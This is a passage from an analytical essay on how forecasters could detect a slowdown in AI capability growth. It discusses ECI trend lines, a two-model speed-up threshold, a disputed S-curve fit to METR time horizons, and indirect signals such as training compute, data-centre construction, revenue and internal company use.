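A slowdown also tends to produce fewer new leaders, which leaves forecasters with fewer measurements when they need more. At 15 points a year, the best models gain two points in seven weeks. At half that pace, companies that release a model only when it offers a gain of about two points will need 14 weeks. That doubles d, which multiplies the wait by the cube root of two, or 1.26, and turns nine months into nearly twelve. If progress stopped, forecasters would have no new leaders to fit a line to and would have to treat that absence as evidence, using the Bayes factors already described.

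If forecasters knew when the slowdown had begun, they could measure how far later models fell below the earlier trend line, which would take only about six months. But they usually have to estimate the date from the same data, and searching through many possible dates makes false alarms more likely.

One could instead compare just two models, as Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* for detecting dangerous speed-ups. They divide a company's gain in score by the time between two of its leading models at least three months apart, and compare the result with a fixed baseline. Their threshold is five times the baseline, which they derived from the companies' own safety policies. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, Claude Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.66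 times the baseline.

Comparing two models is enough to detect a jump that large, but not a halving of the pace over three months. With a standard deviation of two points in each score, the difference between two models has a standard error of 2.8 points, and halving the pace reduces the three-month gain by only 1.9 points.

Release dates can also distort the result. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, its pace would have been only 1.8 times the baseline. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know it. They also say the baseline should stay fixed. If it is always the recent average, a gradual change, including a slowdown, becomes part of the baseline and never stands out.

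### An S-curve with an early turning point

The best-known recent claim to have found a slowdown in the data comes from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated February 5, 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the turning point, after which growth slows, at June 6, 2025. They aimed to show that forecasts of continued exponential growth were fragile, and did not claim to have proved a plateau.

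An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. The leading model that June was o3, whose time horizon *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts at around 110 minutes. The curve therefore implied that time horizons would level off at a little under four hours.

The data did show slower growth in the preceding months. METR's time-horizon estimates rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, or 1.7 times in seven months. At the long-run pace they would have doubled. But Ge and colleagues fitted their curve in a way that gave those months far more weight than earlier ones. They minimised squared errors in the time horizons themselves, while METR fits its trend to their logarithms. With their method, a 20% error for a model with a two-hour horizon counts 576 times as much as a 20% error for a model with a five-minute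 one. The curve therefore follows the last few models closely and is barely affected by the years of growth before them.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because METR did not choose its curve to minimise that error. They also tested both curves on the data used to fit them.

#### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

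The deeper problem is that an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it gets fairly close to its ceiling. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains this with the equation behind the simplest S-curve, the logistic:

growth per year = r × y × (1 − y/K)

y is the current level and K is the ceiling. When y is small compared with K, the last factor is close to one, and the curve grows exponentially at the rate r. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months far below the ceiling:

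| Current level as a share of the ceiling | Current doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.04 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months |
| 20% | 5 months |
| 50% | 8 months |

The reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. That range is too wide to distinguish a ceiling five times above the current level from one 100 times above it. METR gives a similar reason for not using an S-curve, warning that small differences in the early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes".

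The reanalysis also fitted four curves to the data, one of them with a ceiling, and found that they matched past data about equally well. Their forecasts differed on when models would complete month-long tasks half the time. The exponential gave September 2028 and one of the accelerating curves gave November 2027, while the curve with a ceiling almost never reached that level. A good fit to past data was therefore weak evidence for or against a plateau.

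#### What later models showed

Before the preprint appeared, METR had already published a result above the implied ceiling. On December 19, 2025, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Ge and colleagues' data did not include that model. The result partly supported the sceptics, since Opus 4.5's horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The post *METR Time Horizons* suggests that noise may have inflated recent 50% horizons, because the 50% and 80% horizons had previously risen together.

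Claude Opus 4.6 came out the same week as the preprint. By then, METR had switched to a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 56%, so the ceiling should rise by about as much, to a little under six hours. METR's main estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, about twice the adjusted ceiling. Only the most pessimistic estimate, about five hours and 20 minutes, is below the ceiling.

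Ge and colleagues' second model has held up better. It treats an AI system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. Each new technology speeds up growth as an older one levels off, and growth stays roughly exponential until the last one levels off. This is a plausible account of how AI moved from pretraining to reasoning. But it can't predict when the next technology will arrive, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to others.

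This version put the turning point for reasoning at June 6, 2026, and departed from METR's extrapolation about a month later. Evidence since then points against a slowdown. On METR's longer tasks, the exponential trend continued in November, and Claude Fable 5.2 was above the earlier ECI trend. Still, a slowdown that began in July could easily not show up in the slope by December.

Longer tasks could also create a false slowdown, or hide a real one. Nguyen and Fithian point out that new tasks may not get harder for AI at the same rate as they get longer. If 40-hour tasks turn out to be much harder than 20-hour ones, time horizons will seem to stall there, even if models keep improving at the same pace. One check is to plot the models' estimated ability without converting it into hours.

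Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* compares the S-curve with other plateaus that forecasters predicted too early, including repeated UN forecasts that falling birth rates were about to level off. These examples were selected because the forecasts failed, but the essay also describes a trend that did flatten, the airspeed record. For trends that nobody understands, it proposes assuming that they will last about as long again as they already have. A trend that has lasted t years then has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s years. Counting from 2019, the essay gives AI's trend a 22% chance of ending within two years.

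That figure depends on the trend's age, which the rule counts from the last change in the trend. Ho and colleagues found a change in April 2024. Counting from then, the trend was about 2.7 years old in December 2026, which gives it a 43% chance of speeding up or slowing down within two years.

### Signs that do not depend on releases

Forecasters who do not want to wait nine months can look for the causes of a slowdown, or for its effects inside companies.

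Data-centre construction gives the earliest warning of a shortage of computing power. A large site takes a year or more to plan and build, and its land, buildings and power supply are hard to hide. Many cancellations at once would suggest slower growth in computing power one to three years later. Local vetoes, such as those by American voters in November 2026, matter less if the company can build somewhere else.

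Data center construction would be a poor guide to progress if researchers ran out of ideas. Builders would keep working on sites that companies had already paid for, so spending could reach a record a year after models stopped improving. Companies also use new sites to serve existing customers, not just to train models, so a boom may show only that people are using AI more.

**Training compute**, the amount of computation used to train the largest models, is more closely tied to capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that if compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, with a wide range of 0.1 to 0.5, compared with an overall trend of 0.55. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a similar split, attributing 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms and the rest to computation.

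An end to growth in training compute would therefore roughly halve the pace of progress, a change that takes nine months to show in the ECI. Someone who knew how much compute companies were using could expect the slowdown before it appeared in any scores. But companies seldom publish their training compute, so outsiders usually have to estimate it after a model comes out.

Figures for individual models can also mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and used roughly a fifth of its training compute, yet it scored higher on Ho and colleagues' scale. Anyone who judged progress by the size of the latest leader's training run would have concluded that it collapsed in August 2025. It is safer to measure total computation across several companies over a year or more.

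**Company revenue** is a late sign of a slowdown. Customers need time to find uses for a new model, so sales can keep growing for years on abilities that already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in roughly the first eight months of 2026, but some of that growth would probably have happened even if their models had stayed the same.

Revenue can fall while models improve, if competition forces prices down. The premium customers will pay for the newest model is a better sign of progress than total revenue. If models stopped improving, cheaper rivals would catch up and that premium should shrink. A long fall in revenue would still matter, because it could leave companies unable to pay for the next round of data centres.

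**AI use inside companies** could reveal a slowdown before the public models do, because staff use new models weeks or months before anyone else. In a real slowdown, each new internal model would do few tasks that the last one could not, and the tasks employees delegate would stop getting longer. Naam's comparison of OpenAI's internal time horizons with METR's chart is an early attempt to track this, but it covers only four months.

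AI use can also increase without any improvement in the models, as employees learn what to delegate and companies build better tools. Some measures have a maximum, just as benchmarks do. Once AI writes more than 80% of a company's code, that share can rise by less than 20 points, however much the models improve. Employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are even less reliable, as METR's 2025 experiment with programmers showed.

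The strongest internal evidence comes from comparing successive models on the same work, with each model dated by when staff first got access, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic. This comparison can show whether a company has stopped improving its models or has only stopped releasing them, which no public chart of release dates can do. For now, outsiders get this evidence only when a company agrees to provide it.
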